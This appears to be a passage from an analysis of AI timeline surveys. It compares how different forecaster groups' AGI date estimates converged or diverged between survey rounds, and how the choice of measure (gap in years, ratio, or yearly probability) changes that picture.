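| | At first | Both waits halve | Both waits fall by ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group's wait | 30 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| Second group's wait | 74 years | 37 years | 64 years |
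| Gap | 44 years | 22 years | 44 years |
| Ratio | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Yearly chance, first group | 2.3% | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| Yearly chance, second group | 0.9% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

When both waits halve, the difference in yearly chance nearly doubles, from 1.4 percentage points to 2.7. The same change in opinion can therefore look like convergence when measured in years, no change when measured as a ratio, and growing disagreement when measured in yearly probability. For someone planning a training programme or a pension, the gap in years probably matters most. The ratio is better for judging whether two groups have come to see AI progress in the same way, but when a milestone is close, small differences in years change the ratio a lot. If one forecaster expects the milestone in one year and another expects it in three, the ratio is 3 even though they hardly disagree.

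This problem occurs in practice with ESPAI's two milestones. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates fell from 104 years to 56, while the ratio of the waits rose from about 3.7 to 4.1.

### Groups with two dates

Few pairs of communities have AGI date estimates from two different times, and no pair has estimates from the same people answering the same question both times. In the table, the gap is the first group's date minus the second's, and the ratio is the first group's wait for AGI divided by the second's.

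| Groups | When | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and Metaculus users | 2022, then winter 2024–25 | 20 years, then 11 | 2.1, then about 2.7 |
| Researchers educated outside Asia and in Asia | 2016, then 2023 | roughly 20–25 years, then 11 | 1.7–1.8, then about 1.6 |
| Superforecasters and experts | 2022, then 2026 | 14 years, then −3 | 1.6, then 0.9 |

AI researchers and Metaculus users both moved their forecasts earlier. The researchers' date moved by 18 years and the Metaculus date by nine, which narrowed the gap between them. But Metaculus users shortened their expected wait by more than 60%, compared with about half for researchers, so the ratio between the two waits grew. The two groups were forecasting different milestones, so the size of the gap at either time means little. The change is more informative because each group answered the same question twice.

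The regional gap fell by about half in years but hardly changed as a ratio. Both estimates of the gap are rough reconstructions, and the earlier one dates from long before 2022. For North America and Asia alone, the ratio was about 2.9 in the 2016 regression and 1.6 in the 2019 survey, but the 2019 survey used an easier milestone. If the gap between those two regions did narrow, it did so before ChatGPT was released.

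Only superforecasters and experts converged on both measures, but XPT and LEAP used different definitions and different experts. LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 is better evidence. On that question, the gap between superforecasters and experts halved, while the gap between experts and the public grew slightly, from 0.68 to 0.81 levels.

There is no second estimate of the public's date to compare with the first. If the Forecasting Research Institute repeats its question about eight-hour software tasks, the answers could show whether the public's estimate of 2037 is moving towards the experts' estimate of 2030. By then, though, the experts' date may be too close for the ratio between the two groups' waits to mean much.

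Industry and academic researchers can't be compared over time either, since the difference between them was estimated in 2019 but not later. For AI safety researchers, there is the 2026 poll of leaders but no earlier data from a similar group. There is no estimate for economists, because Karger and Kuusela (2026) did not ask them when they expected AGI.

AI Impacts could fill some of these gaps without another survey by using one method to calculate dates for each region and sector from the answers it already holds for all four rounds. Grace and colleagues mention that many researchers have taken an ESPAI survey before. If AI Impacts can still match those people's replies across rounds, it could find out how many of them moved their HLMI dates after 2022, and whether those who had given the latest dates moved them furthest.
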